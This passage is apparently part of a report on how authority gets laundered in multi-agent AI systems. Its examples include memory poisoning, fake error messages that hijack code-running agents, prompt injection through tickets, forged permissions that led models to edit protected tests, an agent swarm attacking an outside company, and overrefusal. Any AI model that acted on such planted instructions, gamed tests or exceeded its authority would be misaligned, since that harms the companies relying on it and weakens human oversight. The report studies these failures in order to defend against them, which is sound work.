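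Claude Opus 4.8 helped write the cases, which the researchers then reviewed. Recent models, such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote the notes. None of these models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the results don't show how those companies' models would keep such notes.

### A saved document returns as trusted context

A document in shared storage can affect agents long after it arrives. For example, someone uploads a file that reads like a company policy, and the system stores it alongside genuine policies with no record of who sent it. Weeks later, an agent searching for guidance finds the file and follows it. The agent may then save its own report to the same store, where the next agent can find it as a second document supporting the first.

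Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call the deliberate version "semantic norm drift". They planted 70 documents, one at a time, in the shared store of a three-agent reporting system. The documents, 50 on finance and 20 on health records, imitated compliance policies and were meant to make the agents include customer or patient identifiers in reports that should have left them out. An attacker would need only permission to upload a file. Four safety classifiers (models that label text as safe or harmful) checked the documents when they entered the store and when agents retrieved them, and checked the finished reports.

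The study's abstract reports that the four classifiers detected nothing across 510 checkpoints. In the results section, the count is 508 and applies only to AprielGuard, the one trained to recognise attacks on memory. Granite Guardian also flagged nothing, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents at upload. A company that ran all four classifiers and acted on any alarm would have caught some of the attacks.

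The study then looked at the 65 of 70 documents it classed as "valid", meaning that they got past AprielGuard and Granite Guardian and changed the agents' behaviour. This criterion selects for success, though it excluded only five documents. For 59 of the 65, the written reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document as the authority for including the identifier. This is the most direct evidence in any of these experiments of an agent treating planted text as a rule it had to obey, but it comes from one small model that had also helped to write the documents.

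The amount of harm found depends on how it is measured. A text search found the forbidden field in 19% of outputs, while a judging model found it in 88%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to reports that convey an identifier without using the field's exact name. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, but these were small open models from 2025 or earlier. Larger models might be harder to fool, or they might follow apparent policy more closely.

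The researchers also applied three published methods for finding the cause of a failure to 64 cases in which a planted document had caused harm. One method attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases, another attributed it to the model in half and the memory in the other half, and the third returned an ambiguous answer every time. The abstract says that the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 cases, which is true only of the first method. Misattribution is still serious for the company, because an investigator who blames the model may retrain it and leave the document in place.

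One sign of this kind of laundering is an agent citing a policy that no policy owner issued. Another is behaviour that continues when someone replaces the model but stops when they remove a document. Ahad and colleagues removed documents and reran the system, and found the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack cases where the test could produce a result, with no false alarms in 14 harmless cases.

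An honest employee can cause the same trouble by saving a draft payment procedure in the shared folder and forgetting to delete it. In either case, labels on uploaded files may help only until an agent summarises the file and saves the summary as the company's own work.

### Data gains standing by arriving through a tool

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines semantic laundering as the process in which a weakly supported claim crosses an interface that the system trusts and is then treated as well supported, even though no step added any evidence.

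Suppose the orchestrator calls a tool named "supplier check" to verify the supplier's new account. The tool passes the reading agent's summary to another language model, which replies that the change looks genuine. The reply enters the orchestrator's context as a tool result, in the same form as the result of a payee database lookup, and the orchestrator records that the account has passed a check. But the second model received only the summary, so it had no information about the account that the orchestrator lacked.

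An observer can notice this by asking what the tool would have returned if the claim had been false. A bank's account-name lookup would probably have returned a different answer, but a model given the same summary would not.

Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into three types. Observers read the state of the world, computations transform existing observations, and generators produce new claims. Their "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing" assumes a system that treats agent and tool outputs as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-written claims affect its confidence in other claims. In such a system, one model's claim can gain support from a second model's assessment of it, which they call circular justification.

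The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, but it's weaker than the name suggests. The paper's definition counts only new observations and externally validated rules, so it excludes useful work such as a second model rereading an invoice and finding an arithmetic mistake. The paper presents an argument but no experiment, so it doesn't show how often real systems go wrong this way.

They also address belief rather than permission, and the scheme has a gap even as a guide to belief. It counts a database query as an observation, but if a supplier can enter its own bank details in the database, the query shows only what the supplier entered.

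### An attacker uses one agent's report to direct another

Agents, like tools, can make content seem more authoritative than it is. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) exploited the status reports that agents send to their orchestrator. A user asks for the contents of a web page or file that imitates an error message and includes a supposed fix. The agent that reads it reports the error, the orchestrator plans as it would for a real error, and a third agent, which can run code, carries out the fix. In the experiments, this gave the attacker control of the machine.

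The study tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It used two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error message for each combination of model and orchestrator, with ten runs of each. The published success rates for the main web-page attack, averaged across models, range from 45% to 64%. Some of these averages seem to have been swapped, because those printed for the web attack on AutoGen match the study's results for a local-file attack, and vice versa. Recalculating from the individual models' results gives a higher range, roughly 49% to 77%.

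According to the paper, the attack works where both direct and indirect prompt injection fail. For indirect injection, the researchers tried three older templates, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs. For direct injection, they had the user openly ask for the malicious action, which is not what the term usually means. The success rate ranged from 0% to 50% across the frameworks, mostly because the Gemini models tended to comply. GPT-4o never complied with the open request, but the web attack succeeded against systems built on it in 58% to 90% of runs.

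The GPT-4o result fits the idea that a request gains authority as it passes between agents, but doesn't isolate that cause. The open request was obviously dangerous, while the attack looked like routine troubleshooting, so the wording changed along with the source. The attack is also a kind of indirect injection, since it arrives in content that an agent reads. None of the baselines gave the same text to a single agent working alone, which would have shown how much the chain contributed.

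The logs give clearer evidence of loss between agents. A refusal or warning protects the chain only if it reaches the agent that decides what happens next. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator without passing them on. The orchestrator then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write the harmful code, another wrote it with a note not to execute it, and a third executed it.

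The models are at least two generations behind current ones, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's systems. The 2026 experiments on memory and delegation show newer models still acting on whatever another agent or an old note passes them, but those experiments didn't include this kind of attack. Such a hijacking would appear in a log as an action that the user's task didn't need, justified only by a status report from an agent that had just read outside content.

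### Permitted steps add up to something nobody authorised

Authority can also go astray when every agent stays within its own permissions and every check succeeds. Suppose the manufacturer has automated its supplier records:

1. An invoice gives a new email address for the supplier. The records agent may update contact details from invoices, so it does.
2. The same invoice asks for payment to a new bank account. The checking agent may confirm such a request by writing to the contact address on file. It writes to the new address and receives a yes.
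3. The payee agent may change an account after a confirmation, and does.
4. The clerk asks for payment of the week's invoices. The payment agent sends €4,800, which is within her limit, to the account now on file.

The company allowed each of these steps, but nobody there authorised their combined effect, which was to let whoever wrote the invoice change where the company sends its money. This is laundering if the writer is a fraudster, and an innocent failure if the supplier really did change its bank and email provider in the same month. The log looks the same in both cases until someone complains that the money is missing.

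Gallo's rule that no step may have more authority than the one before it would stop this chain at the third step, but only if the system treated it as one chain. The invoice started with permission only to update contact details, so no later step that it caused could change an account. But the confirmation arrives as a new email, and because the system has lost the link back to the invoice, the payee agent will probably treat the email as a separate event with its own authority.

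When a request and its supposedly independent confirmation have the same source, an observer can discover this only by tracing the evidence backwards, because each log entry looks normal on its own.

The experiments above provide little evidence of how common this is. Xu and colleagues come closest because their agents have to complete several permitted steps and stop before a reserved one, but each violation is still a single forbidden call. Cerruti and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues also score one action at a time. Such a test would pass all four steps of the supplier example.

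## Incidents in which a trusted route was taken for permission

Real incidents have mostly been cruder than the laboratory ones. In 2026, hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. In August 2025, a thief used credentials stolen from the maker of Drift, a chat agent, to copy data from other companies' systems. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that developers use to reach AI models. The fourth case, on the business platform ServiceNow, was a demonstration by researchers rather than an attack. In the fifth, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an evaluation.

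### Instagram's account recovery

According to 404 Media, which first reported the takeovers, Meta announced in March 2026 that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords. People locked out of Instagram could ask the assistant to email them a reset link.

In a video described by Willison (2026), a hacker gives the assistant the target's username and the hacker's own email address, asks it to connect the two, and promises to send back the code. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains why this worked. The system should have compared the address with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it sent the password-reset link to the new address. The attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned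 on two-factor authentication.

The recovery system accepted a request because it came through the support tool, and reset the password using Meta's own authority. The code in the video may have made the exchange look like verification, but a code sent to a new address proves only that the requester can read mail there. The manufacturer's checking agent made the same mistake when it wrote to an address taken from the invoice.

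The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people as affected and date the breach to 17 April. Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May. Word of the trick began to spread on Telegram that same day, according to Krebs on Security (2026), so Meta may have learned of it from the publicity. In its Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound, because some owners may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts. Internal documents seen by the New York Times put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, of which 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 had their usernames changed (Isaac and Tan, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, 2026). The affected accounts included that of the Obama White House, dormant since 2017.

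Meta says that it disabled the tool on the day it found the problem, cancelled the reset links the faulty code had produced, and made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. The repair may have taken longer than Meta's account suggests, because more users reported losing their accounts the day after a spokesperson said the issue was fixed, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The internal documents also show that Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and leave its other AI products running.

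*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, a Reuters analysis in the Miami Herald, describes attackers who persuaded the chatbot to give them access. Meta's spokesperson told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the agent itself was not the cause. Meta has an obvious interest in that explanation, but Willison, who harshly criticizes the design, also thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection. The attackers made an ordinary request and the software behind the assistant carried it out, so they didn't need to disguise an instruction as data.

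A more suspicious model might have refused some of these requests, but it would have been less reliable than ordinary code, which can compare two email addresses every time. Removing the assistant from account recovery altogether would have a downside, since Meta says 30% more people in the United States and Canada recovered hacked accounts last year because of its support agents.

### Drift's tokens

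Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let visitors get in touch, and had connected it to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps its customer records and support cases. For this connection, Drift held a token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password.

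Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes how the attacker got hold of such tokens:

1. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it stored code, and downloaded some of the contents.
2. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections.
3. With those tokens, the attacker read data in the customers' own systems.

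Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account when CyberScoop reported on the investigation.

The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers also used tokens for a separate email connection to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

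Salesforce trusted connections from Drift, and the thief used genuine Drift tokens to act with the authority that each customer had given Drift. Nobody checked whether Drift was the one using the tokens. This could have been checked because all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known set of internet addresses, as Salesloft told its partners after the theft. A rule that refused Drift's tokens from any other address would have blocked logins from the attacker's own servers.

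The tokens also gave broad access, including the ability to export years of old support conversations, which a tool for starting chats with website visitors presumably didn't need. In Cloudflare's case, the attacker logged in on 12 August, listed every type of record in the system, and spent part of the next few days studying how the support team worked. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from other logs.

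Some of those conversations contained credentials that customers had pasted into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let a program use its services) in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues think the thief's main purpose was to collect such credentials. A customer who pasted a key into a ticket had unknowingly put it within reach of a chat vendor the customer may never have dealt with, a connection that would be hard to find in anyone's records.

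Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected. Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft took Drift offline for eleven days in September, replaced credentials, shortened login sessions on its internal systems and stopped using personal access tokens for its GitHub account. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce system, issued new secrets and began replacing them weekly. Weekly replacement limits how long a stolen token works, but Cloudflare's attacker took less than five days from the first login to the theft. Cloudflare also recommended restricting the addresses from which a vendor can connect and giving each vendor only the access it needs. Those measures seem more likely to have helped.

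### LiteLLM's releases

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of language models. Its makers publish it on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 there under LiteLLM's name. According to an NHS Digital cyber alert, the code in them could steal secrets from a machine and survive a restart. It ran whenever someone used Python in the affected environment, even if they never used LiteLLM.

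LiteLLM believes the incident began with Trivy, a security scanner in its automated build process, according to a company summary reproduced in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the university METU. Integrity360, a security company, says a group called TeamPCP then used a stolen PyPI token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. If both accounts are right, the attackers got in through a security tool that LiteLLM itself ran.

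This chain relied on trust in at least two places. LiteLLM trusted the scanner in its build process, and users trusted packages published on PyPI under LiteLLM's name. The attackers first used LiteLLM's authority to publish, then used the access of whoever had installed the package. PyPI could verify that the publishing token was valid, but not that LiteLLM's developers had approved the release. Requiring a separate approval for each release might have provided that check. Keeping the publishing token where the scanner couldn't reach it might also have helped.

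The attackers also exploited trust in the maintainers to suppress warnings about the malware. Researchers at FutureSearch noticed it because a flaw in it crashed their system. According to Integrity360, the attackers flooded the public report with spam and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". Anyone who trusted the maintainers would then have concluded there was nothing to fix.

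Accounts differ on how long the packages stayed available. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, say it was about 40 minutes. The NHS alert says PyPI quarantined the packages at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. The longer figure fits the other evidence better, because Integrity360 puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, when a 40-minute window would already have closed.

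PyPI and LiteLLM deleted both versions that day. LiteLLM paused its releases, published checksums so that users could verify safe copies, and on 30 March announced a clean version from a rebuilt release process with isolated environments, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Customers who ran its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs) were not affected, because someone had already chosen the exact version of each component and a new release under the same trusted name would not be installed automatically.

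### Agents that acted for other agents

The ServiceNow case involved no theft of credentials. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a weakness in Now Assist, the AI agents on ServiceNow's platform for running company operations. By default, agents there belonged to the same team and could find one another and ask for help. AppOmni's demonstration exploited this:

1. A user with few privileges writes an instruction into a record, such as a support ticket.
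2. A more privileged employee asks an agent to do something harmless with that record.
3. The agent reads the instruction and recruits a more powerful agent to carry it out, for example by copying or changing other records.

The agents ran with the privileges of the employee who had started the task, and each accepted the other as legitimate. Nobody checked whether the employee had asked for the second agent's action. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation, which left customers to change the settings. AppOmni recommended human supervision for powerful agents and separate teams for agents with different duties. Under David C's rule for dropping privileges, the agents would have had only the access of the user who wrote the ticket.

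OpenAI's technical report concluded that a swarm of its agents in a cybersecurity evaluation was the likely culprit in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. None of those agents had authority to permit an attack on an outside company, so their messages couldn't authorise other agents to take part, but many agents acted on them anyway.

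### Which checks failed, and whether AI mattered

| Case | Identity | Authority | Possible without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Failed: a stranger passed as the account's owner | Meta's reset power worked for whoever asked | Yes, if a web form had the same bug |
| Drift | Failed: a thief passed as Drift | The token opened far more than a website chat seems to need | Yes |
| LiteLLM | Failed: a thief passed as the publisher | One token was enough to release new code | Yes |
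| ServiceNow | Held | Failed: one agent's request replaced the employee's permission | Not in this form |
| Hugging Face | Not the main problem | Failed: agents acted on messages that could not authorise an attack | No |

In all three attacks by outsiders, a system mistook one party for another. Better identity checks would probably have stopped each attack, so a company with a limited budget could reasonably fix authentication first and authority later. But those checks would not have limited the damage from a single mistake. The thief who passed as Drift could copy the support cases because Drift's token could read them. Narrower access would have limited the loss even if the thief had still passed as Drift.

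Identity failures are also likely to dominate the public record because the owner of a stolen account complains, and a company that loses personal data may have to notify the authorities, as Meta did. Authority laundering may leave nothing unusual in the logs, so the public cases are poor evidence of how rare it is.

AI was incidental to the Drift and LiteLLM attacks. The thief used Drift's tokens directly and did not need to manipulate its chat agent, and a stolen publishing token would have worked equally well for a package unrelated to language models. At most, AI products made these targets more attractive. Hundreds of companies had connected Drift to their customer records, and a machine that runs a model gateway is likely to hold keys for several AI services.

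The Instagram incident is harder to classify because a web form that lacked the same comparison would have sent the same links. A human support worker might have hesitated to send a link for the Obama White House account to an unfamiliar address, although people fall for such requests too. Meta replaced whatever judgement a worker would have used with software that lacked a basic check.

ServiceNow's problem depended on AI. The attacker could write a request in a ticket in ordinary language and rely on the agent to treat it as an instruction and find another agent with the access to carry it out. Hardy's compiler shows that a program can misuse its authority without any AI, but there the customer had to put a file name where the compiler expected one.

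## Training models to tell whose instructions to follow

In the ServiceNow demonstration, an agent found a sentence in a ticket and acted on it as though its user had asked. AI companies try to prevent this through training. The software around a model labels each message in its context with a role, and the company trains the model to obey the higher role when two messages conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives this order:

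system > developer > user > tool

System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Tool messages contain whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or the text of an invoice. In OpenAI's example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers. If a student asks for the answer, the model should offer a hint instead.

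### How the training works

The idea of training models to prioritize instructions by their source comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because a model can give text from a stranger's web page as much authority as instructions from the application's owner. Its ranking has no separate developer role because application developers wrote the system messages.

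They didn't want models to ignore lower-ranking messages altogether. A car-sales bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't sell a car for $1 when a customer tells it to ignore its instructions. Wallace and colleagues called the first kind of request aligned and the second misaligned, and built different training examples for each:

- For aligned instructions, they took a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into pieces. They placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top.
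- For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking message, or to refuse if that left no way to proceed.

For web pages they used a simpler rule, counting every instruction in the search results as misaligned. That rule is too crude for a payment chain, because an invoice is itself a request, and the agent's job is to act on some of the instructions in it.

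The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that had similar training without them. Resistance to attack rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, without the training, worked much less well. The trained model refused more harmless requests on two test sets designed to detect such refusals. The researchers also expected powerful attacks still to succeed.

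OpenAI's newer training set, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The method can go wrong in three ways. A model may fail a task because the task is hard, which teaches it nothing about rank. A second model acting as judge may score answers wrongly. And the model may discover that refusing everything earns a high score. Guo and colleagues therefore kept the tasks simple, graded them with short programs, and included harmless requests that look forbidden, for which a refusal counts as failure. Each round of training goes as follows:

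1. A task supplies a higher-ranking instruction, such as "never reveal this PIN", with a gap for a lower-ranking message.
2. An attacking model without safety guardrails writes a message for the gap and tries it on the model in training.
3. The attacker sees whether the message worked and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries.
4. The model in training answers the final version several times, and the program rewards answers that keep to the higher-ranking instruction.

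The attacks get harder as training goes on, because the attacker always practises against the latest version of the model. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model, in this way:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe answers, given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Resistance to OpenAI's fixed set of injections | 44% | 100% |
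| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Correct handling of system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Wins against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers give the best idea of what a determined fraudster could do. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack the model, and those who broke a given combination of system and task type shared a bounty, usually $510. They could refine an attack as often as they liked, and they beat the trained model on about one task in nine. Having a second model check the answers reduced this to 7.1%. An automated attacker that trained against the finished model also kept improving, so the perfect score on the fixed injections doesn't mean the problem is solved.

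A model can also score high on resistance while refusing too many harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests that look forbidden, average resistance rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The model learns something narrower than how to judge authority. Guo and colleagues made the right answer depend only on the higher-ranking message so that a program could grade every answer. A lower-ranking message in these tasks therefore never carries a real approval that would change what the model should do. The model also never has to work out what a sender is entitled to.

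Their formula for the hierarchy has the same limit. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be all possible responses and *C<sub>i</sub>* the responses that the *i*-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the highest role. Then:

*B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C<sub>i</sub>* if at least one response satisfies both, and otherwise *B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>

Each role can narrow the set of acceptable responses, and the model ignores a role that would leave no acceptable response. Suppose the clerk's message is "pay this week's invoices" and the invoice adds "to our new account". Paying the new account satisfies both, so there is no conflict for the formula to resolve. It gives the safe answer only if someone has already written "accounts on file only" into a higher-ranking message.

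### What the published rules say about tools and other agents

OpenAI's rule book, the *Model Spec* (2025), is stricter than the formula. Its 27 October edition gives no authority to tool messages, quoted text, images or the model's own earlier messages. The model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that edition also allows relevant tool outputs implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For instance, a user who asks an agent to install a program presumably wants it to follow the program's installation guide. OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 update and the most recent one, in August 2026, mention no change to these rules.

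Delegating authority to a source doesn't oblige the model to accept everything in it. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, and those instructions turn out to include switching off two-factor authentication. The model should stop and ask the user.

The list of roles has no entry for another agent, so an agent's message takes whatever role the software gives it. OpenAI describes the user role as covering both end users and, as "a catch-all", other data for the model. If the orchestrator calls the reading agent as a tool, the summary correctly carries no authority. But the orchestrator may well write to the payment agent in the user role, which gives the stranger's account number the same authority as a user's request.

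Another problem arises when two parties share a role, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank. This rule is sensible when one person changes their mind. But suppose the company repairs the gap in its chain and sends the clerk's €5,000 limit to the payment agent in the user role. The orchestrator's later order to pay €9,400, also sent in the user role, would then replace the limit.

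The Model Spec does better on delegated work. The agent and user agree on a scope, which covers the permitted sub-goals, acceptable costs and side effects, and the points at which the agent must stop and ask. The scope expires after a set time. Sub-agents must work under the same scope and respect later changes, including requests to stop. (An agent that only reads invoices should have a smaller scope than the one that pays them, so "the same" is better taken as a maximum.)

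Only "the original user or developer" can approve a change of scope, so an agent's report that somebody approved the €9,400 invoice isn't enough. But this rule depends on who set the task, not on what that person may approve. In the supplier case, the clerk could raise the limit to €9,400 because she is the original user, even though she has no right to do so. The controller has that right but couldn't approve the change under this rule, because the controller is neither the original user nor the developer. The application's developer can correct this by including the company's approval limits in the developer instructions.

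Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also starts from a ranking of Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. Unlike OpenAI's list of roles, it covers other agents. An orchestrator counts as an operator or user for its subagents, and what the subagents send back counts as information. Operators can't give users more trust than they have themselves.

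These rules work well when an approval is relayed up to the orchestrator. If the reading agent writes that the controller has approved €9,400, the orchestrator learns only that an approval may exist and still has to confirm it. The rules leave more room for error when an order is passed down. The payment agent treats the orchestrator as a principal, so it gives the order to pay the new account a principal's authority. The ban on passing on extra trust should limit that order to what the clerk allowed, but the payment agent can't apply the ban without knowing the clerk's limits, which the orchestrator's message left out.

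### Doubtful messages that ask for more caution

Under the constitution, a model can follow an unverified message that asks it to be more careful, but it needs proof before it accepts one that widens its permissions. Suppose the payment agent receives an unverified message in the controller's name. The agent can comply with an instruction to hold every payment above €3,000, but it should ask for evidence before raising the limit to €10,000.

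The reasoning is sound in most cases. A restriction only takes actions away, so no matter who wrote it, it can't break Gallo's rule that authority never grows along a chain. A forger who can only restrict the agent can't get it to send him money. A wrongly delayed payment is also easier to fix than a payment to a fraudster, because it can still go out tomorrow, while the fraudster's money may be gone for good.

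A policy of obeying unverified requests to stop fails when doing nothing is harmful. A former employee could send a false "stop" on payday, or a rival could hold up the payment for a shipment of medicine. If an agent's job is to block stolen cards, a thief would benefit from making it pause. Stopping halfway can also do damage, such as when the agent has marked an invoice as paid but hasn't yet sent the money. Under the Model Spec, agents should prepare for sudden interruptions by making backups and recording their actions.

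Some instructions that sound like restrictions in effect widen an agent's permissions. "Don't phone the supplier on the old number", "don't trouble the controller with this" and "don't use the account on file, it's closed" all tell the agent to do less, but each also removes a check or leaves the fraudster's account as the only one available. An agent that judges such messages by their cautious tone will get them wrong, so it should treat any message that switches off a check as a request for wider permission.

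In the other cases, it seems best to treat a doubtful "stop" as a pause. The agent holds the payment, tells the clerk through a channel that the sender doesn't control, and resumes or cancels when she answers. Where an hour's delay would do serious harm, the company should decide in advance who may stop the agent, and also require proof that a "stop" comes from one of those people. Anthropic gives great weight to human oversight, including the power to tell a model to stop, but it refers to oversight by "appropriately sanctioned humans", which excludes a stranger with a forged note.

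### What models do with a permission they cannot check

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested how three recent models respond to forged permissions in seven software-repair tasks. Each task contains a real bug and a test that no correct repair can pass. The system message forbids the agent to change the tests, so the only way to get a passing result is to break that rule.

In one version, the first user message includes a note signed "principal", which claims that a human has cleared the agent to edit the tests for this task only. Nothing supports the claim, and the system message outranks it. In the other versions there is no such note, though some mention that another agent edited the tests and either got away with it or had the change reversed. The counts below are runs in which the agent edited a protected test after reading the forged note:

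| Instructions and tools | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed ban, limited tools | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Detailed ban, full set of tools | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| Shorter ban, limited tools | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

In the 52 runs with the note, models made 3 edits to tests, one of which Gemini undid on its next turn. No model edited a test in the 150 runs without the note. Another agent's bad example evidently had little influence, but a sentence claiming authority sometimes led a model to edit a test.

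The numbers are too small to rank the models, since two edits in seven runs would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 71%. Zhang's records of the models' reasoning are more informative. Fable rejected the note because a note from that source couldn't override the standing rule. Gemini tended to treat the note as an attack. Sol weighed the claimed permission against the ban, and seriously considered making the edit in one of seven runs with limited tools and five of seven with the full set. The full set made editing easier but also let the agent do other things, so Zhang doesn't attribute the difference to ease alone.

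Zhang's test included no genuine permissions, so a model that rejected every permission would have scored perfectly. A model could plausibly behave this way, since Claude Sonnet 5 rarely took justified actions in one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. A payment agent that rejected every approval would never be fooled by a forged one, but it would be useless to the controller because it would also reject genuine approvals.

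The wording of the ban also affected whether Fable reported the problem. Under the detailed ban, Fable reported to a human in all 13 runs with the forged note. Under the shorter ban, which required the agent to stop if it found a faulty test, Fable stopped without reporting in all seven runs. In a payment chain, stopping without reporting would leave an invoice unpaid and nobody aware that someone had forged an approval.

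### How much can a model's judgment settle?

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, and because it thinks a model that understands the reasons for its behaviour will handle new cases better. The training results lend some support to this. After training on toy tasks about PINs and forbidden words, GPT-5-Mini did better on attacks and topics it had never practised. Xu and colleagues' office experiment also supports it, since GPT-5.6 Sol as a worker mostly left reserved actions alone even when nobody had passed the restriction on to it.

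Judgment can also catch attacks that ranking instructions misses. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. For example, an invoice might include a polite note saying that the supplier has changed banks. The note contradicts nobody's instructions, so the hierarchy has no conflict to resolve, but a model with some sense of how fraud works might still be suspicious.

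Critics of the ranking approach argue that it depends on labels that can be wrong. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training teaches a model to give more weight to whatever carries a privileged label, and cites attacks that forge the label. A mislabelled message is therefore more dangerous in a well-trained model than in one that ignores rank. Leong's objection to labels inside a shared context concerns the same weakness. Even a correct label doesn't help when the trusted party is passing on a stranger's words. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example of this, in which a user pastes an article into a request without noticing that its last line is an instruction to forward private emails. Under the Spec, the model should ask whether the user meant it.

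*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five ranks of authority and finds no earlier published recipe with more than four. Adding ranks isn't enough for a company, though, because who outranks whom depends on the decision. The controller outranks the clerk on the size of a payment, while whoever keeps the payee record outranks them both on where the money may go but may have no say over amounts. No single ranking of the three gives the right answer to both questions, so the payment agent has to know what each of them may approve.

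The critics have the better argument where an action is expensive and hard to undo. Anthropic says that clear rules make most sense when errors are severe, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when having no firm commitment would invite manipulation. A payment to a new account meets all three conditions. Wallace and colleagues presented their training as an addition to other safeguards, such as asking users to approve certain actions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the logged-in user may do, which would stop the €9,400 payment even if the invoice had misled the model.

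Training is more valuable at hops where there is no payment for a permission check to block. Writing a summary requires no permission, so the check won't detect when the agent reading the invoice fails to say that the account number came from it. Whether the agent says so depends largely on its model and instructions.

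## Tracking where content came from, outside the model

Software can record that an account number came from an invoice, even if the model that read the invoice leaves the source out of its output. The software attaches a label to each piece of data as it enters the system, copies the label to everything computed from that data, and checks the labels before an agent acts. Engineers call this information-flow control. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track what agents do, traces the idea to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work.

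### Labels and permitted sources

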